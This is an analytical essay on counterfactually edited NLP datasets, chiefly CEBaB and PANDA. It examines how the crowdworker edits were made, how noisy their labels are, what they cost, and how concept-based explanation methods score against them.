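The editors' preferences also leave some relevant features unedited. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, investigate why training on label-changing edits helped in some studies but not others. They distinguish robust features, whose relation to the label stays the same in new data, from spurious ones, whose relation may change. In natural language inference, for instance, an editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two children" to "three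 children". If all editors change the verb, the number words stay the same while the label changes, so a model trained on these pairs learns to ignore numbers.

Joshi and He work this out for a linear model with labels of +1 and −1. If the editors reverse every robust feature along with the label, the spurious features keep their old values. Each of those values then appears equally often with both labels in the combined data, so the model correctly gives the spurious features no weight. But if the editors reverse only some of the robust features, the rest also keep their old values, and the model ignores them too.

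Whether such incomplete edits do more harm than good depends on how much of the robust signal they cover. Call this share *a*, and suppose that the robust and spurious signals are equally strong, with all variances equal to 1. The error is the mean squared distance from the predictions of an ideal model that uses only robust features, measured on data where the spurious features no longer have any relation to the label. Without edits the error is 1/6, and with incomplete edits it is (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)). Editing therefore makes the model worse when *a* is below one half. (Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but the assumptions they state lead to one half.)

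They then looked for the same problem in the crowdworkers' edits, which they sorted by type, such as inserting words, adding a negation or changing a number. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on the same amount of unedited data. Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions from 75% to 79%, but lowered it on negations from 69% to 55%. Training on replaced phrases, a much broader category, did less damage. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, training with single-word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested.

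Some edits also strengthened the patterns they were supposed to remove. Hypotheses containing "not" were already likely to be contradictions in the original data, and were even more likely to be in the edited data. On test items where a negation word appears without a contradiction, models trained on the edited data scored 50%, compared with 58% for models trained on unedited data.

Joshi and He studied how to train models, but the gaps in coverage also matter for testing explanations. The training data for natural language inference contained 2,760 examples with a replaced phrase, 344 with a changed number and 200 with a changed negation. If an explanation method was badly wrong about how a model handles numbers, the error would barely change an average over all the edits.

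### Telling the editor which attribute to change

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) told editors to change a person's gender, race or ethnicity, or age. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced PANDA, a set of 98,583 pairs of short texts. Workers received a word that referred to a person and a new attribute for that person, then edited the text so that every reference to the person matched. For example, given a passage about Queen Victoria and the attribute "man", one worker changed "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor" and changed the pronouns throughout.

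Simple software often gets word swaps wrong. One rule-based program changed "her friends cheek", in a sentence about a woman kissing a friend, to "him friends cheek", because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". Word lists are also unreliable for "black" and "white", which usually describe colours rather than race.

Qian and colleagues told workers not to change anything only statistically associated with an attribute, such as the word "surgeon" or the colour pink. The pairs therefore measure a direct effect, much like the CEBaB edits, and exclude any influence gender has through a person's occupation.

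Four experts audited 300 of the texts and found the quality relatively high. Qian and colleagues also estimate that workers agreed on 95% of words. This figure is not comparable with the 25.5% for film reviews, because it appears to include words that neither worker changed, which the film review measure leaves out.

Naming the attribute to change does not always determine which words should change. When the goal was to make someone called Malcolm African American, some workers changed the name and others kept it because they assumed Malcolm already was. Qian and colleagues accepted both choices. In another text, the narrator is about to turn eleven and is as strong as "most boys my age". The worker raised the age to eighteen but left "boys" unchanged.

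PANDA isolates a concept much better than label-changing edits do, but it is a rather easy test of explanations. Qian and colleagues trained a model on the pairs to rewrite further texts, and used it to check classifiers on five standard language tasks. With ordinary training, the classifiers' predictions changed on only about 4% to 5% of texts on average, so an explanation method that always estimated the effect of gender, race and age at zero would usually be close to the truth. To separate good methods from bad ones, a dataset also needs concepts that strongly affect models' predictions, such as the food in a restaurant review. An editor changing such a concept has no single word in the review to start from.

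## How crowdworkers wrote the CEBaB edits

To build CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues turned 2,299 restaurant reviews into 15,089 texts. An editor received a whole review and an **edit goal**, which names one aspect and the value it should have in the new version. The editor chose which words to change to meet the goal, such as making the lobster review negative about the food. Other workers then labelled what each text says about the aspects, and in a third task workers rated every text from one to five stars.

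### The source reviews

The original reviews come from OpenTable, a website where people book restaurants and later review them. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers, had downloaded a larger collection in 2010, and Abraham and colleagues say they sampled from it at random, with a focus on US restaurants. The sample covers 1,084 restaurants. Nearly half the reviews (1,076) are of Italian restaurants, followed by American (654), French (254), seafood (202) and Mediterranean (113).

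Diners on OpenTable also scored the food, service, ambiance and noise separately, and CEBaB uses the same four aspects. But its aspect labels can differ from the diners' scores because they come from crowdworkers, who judged what the text says. For example, one diner gave the noise a score of 2 but wrote only "Overbooked and didnot honor reservation time,put on wait list with walk INS", and four of five workers labelled the noise as unknown.

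Most of the 2,299 diners in the sample were unhappy, with 244 giving one star and 1,207 giving two. Only 123 gave three, which suggests that something besides chance shaped the selection. The mix of ratings affects the CaCE, because better food may raise a model's predicted rating more in a scathing review than in a four-star one. The mix is therefore worth choosing deliberately when repeating the construction.

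Editing made the ratings more even, because changing one aspect of a thoroughly negative review makes the review mixed. Three stars is the most common rating in the finished dataset, with 3,517 texts.

### Two editing tasks

Potts ran the work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk from 31 January to 24 February 2022, using a pool of workers the researchers had already qualified through earlier crowdsourcing projects. Of the 254 workers who took part, 183 wrote edits. They averaged about 70 edits each and were paid 25 cents per edit. CEBaB's public release includes the web forms, so another team could reuse them, but it might get weaker edits from workers it did not know.

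Editors worked from two forms, one for making the review positive or negative about the target aspect and the other for hiding what the diner thought of it. In both cases, Abraham and colleagues write, editors pursued the goal "while holding all other properties of the original text constant".

Taken literally, this covers much more than the other three aspects, and some editors took it that way. One original review began "My pasta dish was flavorless and rubbery and my husband's was cold", followed with a complaint about a 45-minute wait, and ended "Very poor, indeed." To make the review positive about the food, the editor replaced the opening with "My pasta dish was amazing and cooked great". The editor kept the complaint about the wait, including its missing verb, and the last sentence.

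A diner who had enjoyed the pasta might not have ended the review with "Very poor, indeed". Abraham and colleagues also describe the edits as the reviews people would have written "if some aspect of the dining experience were changed". If "Very poor, indeed" was partly a verdict on the food, an editor had to choose between keeping the sentence, which holds the text constant, and removing it, which gives a more believable account of a better meal.

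Hiding an aspect does not correspond to a change in the dining experience, because the food was good or bad whether or not the diner wrote about it. CEBaB's causal graph nevertheless treats "unknown" as a third value alongside positive and negative. Edits that hide the food are useful for measuring how a model responds when a review does not mention it, but they do not measure the effect of better or worse cooking.

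Each aspect of a review already has one of the three values, so an edit can change it to either of the other two. With four aspects, a review can have up to eight edits. The researchers' toy version of the lobster review has all eight, but the real reviews average about 5.6 each, for a total of 12,790.

Some goals require the editor to invent details that are not in the review. The review "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant" does not mention noise. An editor who had to make the noise negative changed it to "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant". The edit also removed the word "HOTEL", which the diner seems to have meant as a criticism. The majority rating fell from three stars to one. If a model also treats "HOTEL" as a criticism, its response to this edit reflects both changes and can't be attributed to noise alone.

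### Which texts form a pair

An **edit pair** is two texts that come from the same original and whose labels differ in only one aspect. A label is the value that at least three of five workers chose. The edit goal is stored separately and is not used to identify pairs. If an editor tried to hide the opinion of the food but most workers still read the text as positive about it, the text is labeled positive for food.

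The rule also catches some unintended changes. Suppose an editor makes the food worse and accidentally makes a friendly waiter sound rude. If the workers label the service as negative, the edited text differs from the original in two aspects, so the texts do not form a pair. Since 99% of the edits reached their goal, catching unintended changes is probably the more important use of the rule.

Two edits of the same review can form a pair without the original. "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" and "Excellent decor, but rude waiter" both match the original on service, ambiance and noise, so they differ only in food, which is negative in the first and unknown in the second. For each aspect, the original and its two edits give three pairs. A review with all eight edits therefore gives twelve pairs, eight of which include the original.

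These extra pairs cost nothing, but neither text in a pair is a real diner's review. They can also combine unintended changes from two edits. In one pair about a Sunday jazz brunch, one version praises the server in the middle, while the other ends with "The only bad spot was the horrid service." The first calls the ambiance "quiet" and the second "quite", so at least one edit also changed the spelling.

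Any change that leaves the other aspect labels the same can pass the label check. One edit, meant to make the ambiance negative, reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Another edit of the same original, meant to hide the ambiance, reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most workers labelled the ambiance as negative in the first and unknown in the second, so the texts form a pair. But the diner's overall verdict also reverses, and the majority rating goes from one star to five, so a model's response to this pair reveals very little about the effect of ambiance.

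### How many pairs there are

Abraham and colleagues report the following numbers of pairs. The totals are sums of their figures.

| Aspect | Negative and positive | Negative and unknown | Positive and unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 | 3,505 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 | 2,646 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 | 2,004 |
| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 | 1,613 |
| All | 3,841 | 2,966 | 2,961 | 9,768 |

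Each pair can measure a change in either direction.

The full dataset has 1,316 pairs with negative and unknown food, but only 208 with negative and unknown noise. The test set contains about 11% of the texts, so if the pairs are spread in proportion, it has roughly 147 of the food pairs and 23 of the noise pairs. If the individual effects in each group have a standard deviation of one star, the average effect has a standard error of about 0.08 stars for food and 0.21 for noise. A comparison between two explanation methods on this noise change could therefore easily rank the worse method higher by chance. An overall average would not reveal the problem, because the 208 pairs are only 2% of the total.

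The total is also surprisingly low. If every review had all eight edits and every edit changed only its target, there would be 12 × 2,299 = 27,588 pairs. The actual total of 9,768 is smaller even than the number of edits. An edit that changes the target label and nothing else should form a pair with its original, so at least 3,000 edits apparently did not. There are several possible reasons:

- The edit also changed the label of another aspect.
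- The original already had the requested value.
- The workers did not reach a majority on a label.
- Nobody labelled the aspect. The 15,089 texts have 60,356 combinations of text and aspect, and workers labelled 46,653 of them.

The published totals do not show how much each of these contributed. The noise figures are especially odd because there are over five times as many pairs with negative and positive noise as pairs with negative and unknown noise, even though 5,883 of the 9,541 texts with noise labels do not reveal an opinion about noise. If an original doesn't mention noise, a single edit, such as an added complaint, creates a negative and unknown pair, while a negative and positive pair takes two edits. It would be worth recounting the noise pairs from the released labels before using them.

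### Training and test sets

Abraham and colleagues divided the texts into a training set, a development set for tuning and a test set. They put each original and all its edits in the same set. Otherwise a model could be trained on the lobster review and then tested on the version with terrible lobster, which has most of the same words.

The researchers did not separate the editors in this way, because they wanted large development and test sets. The same person's edits can therefore appear in both training and testing, which could be a problem if editors have recognisable habits, especially since the ten most active editors wrote about 2,600 texts, a fifth of all edits. To check, the researchers trained RoBERTa to identify which of these ten had written a text. It was right 14% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the editors' habits seem to be only slightly recognisable.

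If at least one text in a group had no majority star rating, the researchers put the whole group in the training set, so all 1,879 such texts are there. They make up about one text in eight, and a group contains between six and seven texts on average. If such texts were spread randomly across the groups, only about 42% of the groups would have none and could be used for testing.

This makes the test set clearer than the dataset as a whole. It leaves out reviews that readers interpret differently, and also clear reviews with one unclear edit. Groups with more edits are more likely to contain an unclear text, which may be why the development and test groups average 6.2 texts and the training groups 6.7. An explanation method could do well on this test set and still fail on ambiguous reviews, where a model's behaviour may be hardest to predict.

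The researchers wanted to avoid any doubt about how to score models on the test set. This makes sense for measuring a classifier's accuracy, which requires a correct star rating for every text. But a reference effect doesn't need one, so excluding texts with unclear aspect labels would have been enough for testing explanations. Only 667 of the 46,653 aspect labels lack a majority, so this would have kept many more groups available for testing.

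The training set has two main versions. The inclusive version contains all 11,728 texts from the training groups, and the exclusive version contains one text from each of the 1,755 groups. Abraham and colleagues used the exclusive version to train the models they wanted to explain, because a model that sees a review together with its edits can learn the effect of each aspect by comparing them. Few real models are trained on such data. An explanation method trained on the edits would have a similar advantage over methods that were not.

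Classifiers trained on the inclusive version are more accurate, although the gain is modest for BERT. On the test set, BERT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over the five star ratings) was 0.73 with the inclusive version and 0.70 with the exclusive one. An LSTM, an older and simpler type of network, scored 0.68 with the inclusive version and 0.60 with the exclusive one.

Even the exclusive version may not closely resemble ordinary reviews. A training group has one original and an average of 5.7 edits, so picking a text at random from each group would give an edited text about 85% of the time. Edits change one aspect and leave the others alone, which weakens the natural link between good food and good service. Methods that confuse correlation with effect would then make smaller errors than they would on real reviews. Abraham and colleagues also released a training set called "observational",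 which presumably contains only unedited reviews. It would be better for studying confounding.

### What the edits cost

Editors earned 25 cents per edit. Workers in the two labelling tasks earned 35 cents for a batch of ten examples, or 3.5 cents per example, and five workers labelled each example.

The estimate depends heavily on whether one example in the aspect-labelling task was a text with all four aspects to judge or a text with only one. The sample record that Abraham and colleagues published suggests that workers judged one aspect at a time. Five workers labelled the text for service, five entirely different workers labelled it for noise, and nobody labelled it for food or ambiance. If each worker had judged the whole text, the same five people would appear under every aspect. If workers did judge each aspect separately, the 46,653 labels required 233,265 judgements.

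| Task | Workers | Paid work | Rate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing edits | 183 | 12,790 edits | $0.25 | $3,200 |
| Labelling aspects | 174 | 233,265 judgements | $0.035 | $8,160 |
| Giving stars | 155 | 75,445 ratings | $0.035 | $2,640 |
| All | 254 | | | $14,000 |

Many people worked on more than one task, so the worker counts for each task add up to more than 254. If workers judged all four aspects for a single payment, the total would be only about $8,500. Neither figure includes the platform's fees, the earlier projects that qualified the workers, or the researchers' time.

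The edits cost $14,000 in total, or about $1.10 each, and more than three quarters of that paid for checking rather than writing. Each usable pair cost about $1.40. The cost was low partly because editors were paid little per edit. The experts who wrote contrast sets for Gardner and colleagues usually needed one to three minutes per edit, and at that speed CEBaB's editors would have earned between $5 and $15 an hour.

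Toker and colleagues also object to the cost of human-written counterfactuals. The cost looks manageable for a research project on short reviews with four aspects, but it rises quickly with more concepts, because each one requires more edits and another label on every text. At CEBaB's rates, a complete set of eight edits with all its labels would cost about $10 per review. With eight concepts, each review would need 16 edits and each text eight labels, at a cost of about $31 per review. Longer texts would presumably cost more, since editors and labellers would have more to read.

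## How the labels were checked and how noisy the edits are

CEBaB's labels come from two checking phases. In both, an answer needed at least three of five votes to become the majority. Workers labelled an aspect as positive, negative or "Can't tell", which became the label "unknown". They rated the whole text from one to five stars.

Abraham and colleagues report that 99% of the edits had a majority label matching the edit goal, and that 88% of the texts had a majority star rating. The two figures are hard to compare because workers had three options for the aspect label and five for the star rating, which makes a majority easier to reach on the label. If five workers answered at random, at least three would agree on an aspect label 63% of the time and on a star rating 29% of the time. They would agree on the editor's intended label 21% of the time.

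Each label is the majority vote of five workers, so it can hide disagreement. For "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three workers labelled the food as negative, one as unknown and one as positive. The food label is therefore negative, just as it would be if all five had agreed. The release includes the individual answers, so a researcher could require at least four workers to agree instead.

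Even unanimous labels don't show that the rest of the text stayed the same. In the "HOTEL restaurant" edit, which added a complaint about noise but also dropped the word "HOTEL", all five workers labelled the noise as unknown before the edit and negative after it. In another pair, one text begins "Food was disgusting and very unreasonable!!!!!" and then praises the staff, while the other contains only the praise. The second text omits the food, as intended, but also omits what looks like a complaint about prices. The majority rating rises from two stars to five, and CEBaB has no price label that could reveal the extra change.

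### Labels copied from the original

Hugging Face hosts a simplified copy of CEBaB that makes the labels easy to read side by side. According to the *Dataset Card for "CEBaB"*, the copy gives the median star rating instead of the majority. It leaves an aspect blank if it has no label or no majority, and the aspect labels are otherwise unchanged.

The first 16 and last four reviews in the training data have 100 edits in total. In 17 of these, the label of the target aspect does not match the edit's goal. One editor who had to make the ambiance positive added "Everything was dingy and outdated." Hiding the reviewer's opinion of the food was especially difficult, and 7 of 15 attempts failed. One editor deleted a sentence praising the food but kept "We loved our lunch at Chops", which most workers read as positive about the food.

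Of these 100 edits, 17 failed, while a 1% failure rate would produce about one failure, though the edits are not a random sample. The published 99% may instead be the share of aspect labels that have any majority, whether or not it matches the goal. That share is 98.6%, since 667 of the 46,653 labels lack a majority.

The failures do limited damage by themselves, because edit pairs depend on the labels and not on the goals. A bigger problem is that the labels of the other aspects never change. The 100 edits have more than 180 labels for aspects that the editor was not targeting, and every one is the same as the original's, even where the text now says something different:

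| Edit goal | From the edited text | Label that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiance to positive | This is the best place to eat in the North End. | Food: negative |
| Service to positive | The food was good as well as the service. | Food: negative |
| Ambiance to negative | The quality of the food and the service is always inconsistent. | Food and service: positive |
| Food to negative | We hated our lunch at Chops. | Service: positive |

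Abraham and colleagues write that workers labelled each text for each aspect. But five people reading "The food was good as well as the service" are unlikely to agree that the food was bad. The simplest explanation is that workers labelled only the target aspect of an edit, and the other labels were copied from the original review.

The rule for forming pairs may not exclude edits that accidentally change a second aspect. The North End review originally said "There are better places to eat". One editor added that the ambiance was not that good, and the text received two stars. Another, who had to make the ambiance positive, called the restaurant the best place to eat, and the text received five. Both texts are labeled "negative" for food, and their labels differ only for ambiance, which is negative in the first and unknown in the second. They therefore count as an edit pair for ambiance,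 although most of the three-star difference surely comes from reversing the verdict on the restaurant.

Some pairs consist of two identical texts. In one original review, a customer complained that an appetizer took 45 minutes to arrive, and most workers labelled the service as negative. An editor who had to hide the service returned the review unchanged, but most workers then labelled the service as unknown. In another group, two editors working on different aspects both produced "No host to welcome us. Very unorganized with staff and order." The label for noise is negative in one copy and unknown in the other. A model that always gives the same output for the same text will show zero effect on such a pair, so an explanation that wrongly gives noise no effect will get a perfect score on that pair. The last rows of the training data on Hugging Face contain a third set of identical texts,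 "Will not eat there anymore. Very disappointed", but their labels differ in two aspects, so they do not form a pair.

Abraham and colleagues write in the dataset's documentation that they know of no errors or redundancies but that it is safe to assume some exist. Users of CEBaB can remove identical pairs automatically, but fixing the copied labels requires someone to label the missing aspects again. Copying would also mean that the workers made at most about 110,000 aspect judgements, not 233,000, which would lower the estimated cost of the dataset from $14,000 to about $9,700.

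Other projects checked the edits by reading them, as Kaushik and colleagues did with their film reviews. Reading CEBaB's 12,790 edits would take about 70 hours at 20 seconds each. Qian and colleagues audited a small part of PANDA, their dataset of demographic rewrites, and found typos, changes to facts and edits to the wrong attribute. They called the audit preliminary and planned to measure the noise more thoroughly.

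### The effect of each aspect on human ratings

The star ratings also show how much each aspect matters to human readers. For each pair of texts, Abraham and colleagues subtracted one rating from the other, then averaged the differences. The table below gives the results in stars, with the last change reversed so that all the effects are positive. The final column adds the two smaller steps.

| Aspect | Negative to positive | Negative to unknown | Unknown to positive | Sum of the two steps |
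|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.37 | 1.02 | 2.39 |
| Service | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 1.44 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

Food has the largest effect and noise the smallest in every column, as most diners would expect. The "HOTEL restaurant" edit lowered the rating by two stars, about four times the average effect of adding a complaint about noise. Some of the extra drop may come from the strong wording ("extremely loud") rather than from the removal of "HOTEL".

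When a single review has all three versions, the two smaller steps must add up to the change from negative to positive. The averages don't add up this way, and for food the gap is more than half a star, so the columns must be averaging different sets of reviews. The effect of food depends on which reviews an average includes, so comparing figures from different columns can be misleading.

Abraham and colleagues also calculated the effects with only two classes, counting one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and leaving out three-star texts. Changing the food from negative to positive then raised the share of positive verdicts by 77 percentage points, while the same change for noise raised it by only 8. Hiding positive remarks about noise lowered the share by 14 points, more than changing them to negative ones did. If saying nothing about noise is better than complaining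 about it, hiding the praise should have the smaller effect in any fixed set of reviews. The reversal probably reflects small numbers and differences between the reviews in each group.

### Checks on the workers

In 642 cases, a worker checked a text that they had edited themselves. An editor who was trying to make the food sound bad will probably label it as bad even if other readers would not. Abraham and colleagues found that removing these answers affected the majority label in only 24 cases, with no clear pattern, so they kept them to have five answers for every text.

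This check covers only people judging their own work. Of the 254 workers, 183 wrote edits and 174 labelled aspects, so at least 103 did both. Someone who has spent hours adding complaints about noise may be better than an ordinary reader at telling which aspect another editor was trying to change.

RoBERTa struggled to recognise the ten most active editors, but this is only weak evidence that they had no recognisable habits, because the model was trained on only about 2,000 texts. For the top five editors, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. But its average F1 score, which gives each editor equal weight, was about the same as random guessing for the top five (0.16 against 0.15) and worse for the top ten (0.05 against 0.10). A model that mostly picks the one or two editors with the most texts would tend to produce scores like these.

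The test also cannot detect habits that most editors share. For example, when editors had to add something positive to a negative review, they often wrote a short sentence at the end, such as "At least the food was good", "At least the server was nice" or "At least it was nice and quiet". If all editors use this phrase, a model cannot use it to tell them apart, but the model being explained may still be affected by it. Training a classifier to separate edits from original reviews, as Kaushik and colleagues did with film reviews, would be a better test for such habits.

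### How much text the editors changed

Abraham and colleagues measured the distance between each original text and its edited version by counting the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer text. A distance of 0 means no change and 1 means that nothing matches. The distribution of distances peaks near 0.28 and 0.77, so many edits were substantial.

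Changing "average" to "above average" has a distance of only 0.11. The "HOTEL restaurant" edit has a distance of about 0.26, close to the lower peak. Reducing the Chops review to "We loved our lunch at Chops" gives about 0.65, although the editor only deleted one of its two sentences. A careful edit can therefore have a large distance, and an edit with a small distance can still change more than the target aspect.

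A distance near 0.77 can come from deleting about three quarters of a review or from rewriting nearly all of it. Rewriting is much worse for isolating a concept, because new wording brings a new style. One original review in the released data praises a restaurant's "great service, innovative but solid food and moderate prices". An editor who had to make the service negative replaced the whole sentence with three new ones, including "I really dig the food because it tasty and fresh." The new version omits the moderate prices and is much more casual. Very few of the 100 released edits come close to the upper peak, so either these groups are unusual or the peak depends on something they do not show.

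### Two editors with the same goal

In 176 pairs of edits, both edits started from the same review and had the same goal. Comparing the edits in each pair directly tests how much the result depends on the editor. If editing were perfectly consistent, both edits would receive the same rating, apart from differences between raters.

Both versions have a majority star rating in 132 cases, and in most of these the two ratings differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has no major impact on the final rating. That may be too optimistic for the weaker aspects. One star is as large as the average effect of changing the service from negative to positive, and larger than the effect of changing the noise level, so a single edit can easily be misleading about either aspect.

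Two edits' ratings can also differ by only one star when one of the edits has failed. In one double edit in the released data, the original review began "Good food but service needs some tweaking" and then praised the drink and appetizer deals. Both editors had to make the review positive about noise. One added "Quiet and intimate." The other wrote that "service and noise control needs some tweaking", which made the review negative about noise. The median ratings were four and three stars, respectively.

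Some of the difference between double edits comes from the people rating them. Suppose a text is rated 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, like the review with average food. The standard error of its average rating is about 0.24 stars. Two such texts of equal quality, rated by different groups of five, would typically have average ratings about 0.3 stars apart. Abraham and colleagues found that most double edits differed only slightly when they compared average ratings instead of majorities, and part of that small difference may come from the raters rather than the editing.

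The researchers also report that the variation matters less with three classes than with five, and least with two. This is partly because the two-class comparison excludes every pair in which either text has three stars, leaving only 76 of the 132 pairs. Three-star texts are in the middle of the scale, where a small difference in wording is most likely to change the rating.

Two edits with similar ratings can be worded very differently. In the film reviews used by Kaushik and colleagues, the overlap between two editors' changes was only 19.3% for replaced words and 14.3% for insertions. A model that reacts to particular words could respond quite differently to the two versions.

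### The lowest error an explanation can reach

Random differences between editors keep even a perfect explanation from reaching zero error, and double edits can show how large this unavoidable error is.

Suppose two editors independently rewrite the same review for the same goal, and the explained model outputs Y₁ for one version and Y₂ for the other. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the output over all the versions that editors might write. Both versions share the same original review, so its output cancels when we compare the two effects.

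1. A perfect explanation cannot know which version an editor will write, so its best prediction is μ. Its expected squared error is E[(Y₁ − μ)²] = σ².
2. The difference between the two versions is Y₁ − Y₂ = (Y₁ − μ) − (Y₂ − μ). Because the editors work independently, the expected square of this difference is σ² + σ² = 2σ².
3. The lowest possible expected squared error is therefore half the expected squared difference between two editors.

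For example, suppose half of all possible edits make the model output two stars and the other half three. The best prediction is 2.5 stars, which is always wrong by half a star, so its squared error is 0.25. If two editors each write an edit, the model's outputs will match half the time and differ by one star the other half, so the average squared difference between them is 0.5, twice the error of the best prediction.

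The ICaCE-Error averages plain distances, not squared ones, so the exact formula does not apply to it, but the error can still be bounded. For any prediction m, the distance between Y₁ and Y₂ is at most the distance from Y₁ to m plus the distance from m to Y₂, so the expected error is at least half the average distance between two editors' versions. An explanation that predicts μ has an average error no greater than that average distance. If two editors' versions are 0.4 apart on average, for instance, the error of a perfect explanation is between 0.2 and 0.4. This argument also works for lists of probabilities compared by L2 distance, but not for cosine distance.

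Abraham and colleagues measured the variation between editors in human ratings, but the ICaCE-Error depends on the outputs of the explained model, which may vary more or less than those ratings. A model may give quite different probabilities for two versions that both have a majority rating of three stars, and a model that relies on only a few strong words may be unaffected by differences that matter to people. Models also respond more or less strongly than people do to the aspects themselves. When the service went from negative to positive, a BERT classifier that Abraham and colleagues trained raised its rating by 1.42 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for the human readers.

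Measuring the unavoidable error for a particular model would take little compute, because researchers would only need to run the model on the 352 texts in the double edits. The result would be approximate, since 176 pairs are too few to split reliably among four aspects and several kinds of change, and the average for the double edits may not apply to the rest of the data. A new dataset could include several edits for each goal, so that researchers could average the model's outputs on them. With three independent edits, the variance of the average would be a third of the variance with one edit, and so would the lowest possible squared error.

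Comparing two editors' versions of the same text cannot reveal a bias that all editors share. For example, two editors asked to make a restaurant review positive about one aspect of the meal might both add a sentence beginning "At least". The model may then give nearly identical outputs for both versions, so the edits will seem to have little noise, even if a diner who had enjoyed that aspect would have written something warmer. Toker and colleagues argue that scoring against human edits therefore measures how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects.

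## What human-written edits revealed about explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues used CEBaB to compare six published explanation methods with a simple baseline, and most did worse. Later methods roughly halved the error, either by running the model being explained on newly written edits or by learning from the crowdworkers' edits. Some of that gain may come from imitating the crowdworkers, since the test also uses their edits as ground truth.

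### How each method produces an estimate

Suppose the task is to estimate how a model's output for "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" would change if the food were bad. The method does not see the crowdworker's edited version. Three of the seven methods need only labelled reviews and the model's outputs:

- **Approx**, the baseline, looks for a real review with the labels that the edited version should have: negative food, positive ambiance, negative service and unknown noise. It picks one such review at random, runs the model on it and subtracts the model's output for the lobster review.
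- **CONEXP** takes the model's average output on all reviews with negative food and subtracts its average on all reviews with positive food. The estimate is the same for every review, and it mixes the effect of food with that of service if the two usually go together.
- **S-Learner** fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels. It then switches the food label to negative and takes the difference between the two predictions. Because the regression includes all four labels, it can separate food from service.

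Approx and S-Learner need the aspect labels of the review they are explaining, which a separate classifier predicts. The other four methods use the model's internal representation of the text:

- **TCAV** finds the internal direction that best separates reviews with an opinion about the food from reviews without one. It then measures how sensitive the output is to a small step in that direction.
- **ConceptSHAP** finds such a direction for each aspect. It measures how much adding the food direction changes the output, given each possible combination of the other three, and takes a weighted average.
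- **INLP** trains a linear classifier to detect the concept in the internal representation, deletes the information that this classifier uses, and repeats the process ten times. Its estimate is the change in the output after the deletions.
- **CausaLM**, the method by Feder and colleagues, trains a second copy of the language model to ignore food while keeping information about the aspect most correlated with it. The estimate is the difference between the outputs of the two copies.

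Abraham and colleagues had to adapt some of these methods. TCAV originally counted how many inputs a concept pushes towards a class, and ConceptSHAP divided a model's accuracy among the concepts. Neither was designed to estimate a change in probability for a single review, so a poor score may partly reflect the adaptation.

### The first scores

The table shows the errors, averaged over five training runs, for a BERT classifier that predicts one of five star ratings. "Random" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities. The last column is the mean of the three error measures.

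| Method | Told the new value? | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | Yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | No | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
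| ConceptSHAP | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that Approx best captures both the direction and the size of effects, which is a little generous because S-Learner had a lower L2 distance and INLP a slightly lower cosine distance. S-Learner also had the lowest L2 distance on all four five-class models they tested, and on GPT-2 it matched or beat Approx on all three measures. Approx did much better when the classifier only separated good reviews from bad ones, with an L2 distance for BERT of 0.19, compared with 0.31 for S-Learner and 0.51 for CONEXP.

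Approx is crude but hard to beat because the model's output on the original review cancels out of its error. Let f be the model's output, x the original review, x′ the crowdworker's edit and m the real review that Approx picked. The estimate is f(m) − f(x) and the reference effect is f(x′) − f(x), so the error is f(m) − f(x′). Approx therefore only needs to find a review that the model rates like the edit, even if it is about a different restaurant. Abraham and colleagues also suspect that a close connection to the original model makes a method succeed on CEBaB.

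### Two missing baselines

The comparison leaves out an explanation that always estimates zero. Its L2 distance and norm difference would both equal the average size of the reference effects, which Abraham and colleagues do not report. TCAV's scores give an idea of it. If TCAV's estimates are smaller than the reference effects, the average size of the reference effects is at least halfway between TCAV's L2 distance and its norm difference, or 0.80 for BERT. (For a reference effect of size r and an estimate of size e, the L2 distance is at most r + e and the norm difference is r − e, so the two add up to at most 2r.)

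Always estimating zero would therefore give an L2 distance of about 0.8, no worse than Approx. For GPT-2, the same calculation gives about 0.67, while Approx scored 0.72. Approx estimates the size of an effect much better than zero does, but using a single random match adds so much noise that its L2 distance is no better. Of the methods in the table, only S-Learner has a clearly lower L2 distance than always estimating zero.

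Cosine distance has a different problem, which is that it favors any method that subtracts the model's output on the original text. Suppose a three-class model assigns a probability of 1 to one class for each text. It outputs (1, 0, 0) for the original, (0, 0, 1) for the edit and (0, 1, 0) for an unrelated review. The reference effect is (−1, 0, 1). Replacing the edit with the unrelated review gives (−1, 1, 0), which has a cosine distance of only 0.5 from the reference because both effects move probability away from the original class.

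In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) report that replacing the edit with a randomly chosen training text gave a cosine distance of 0.53 for BERT, better than any method in the table. Even a network with random weights, which could barely classify reviews, scored 0.52. A cosine distance of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the effect of food, even though it is much lower than the random baseline's 1.00.

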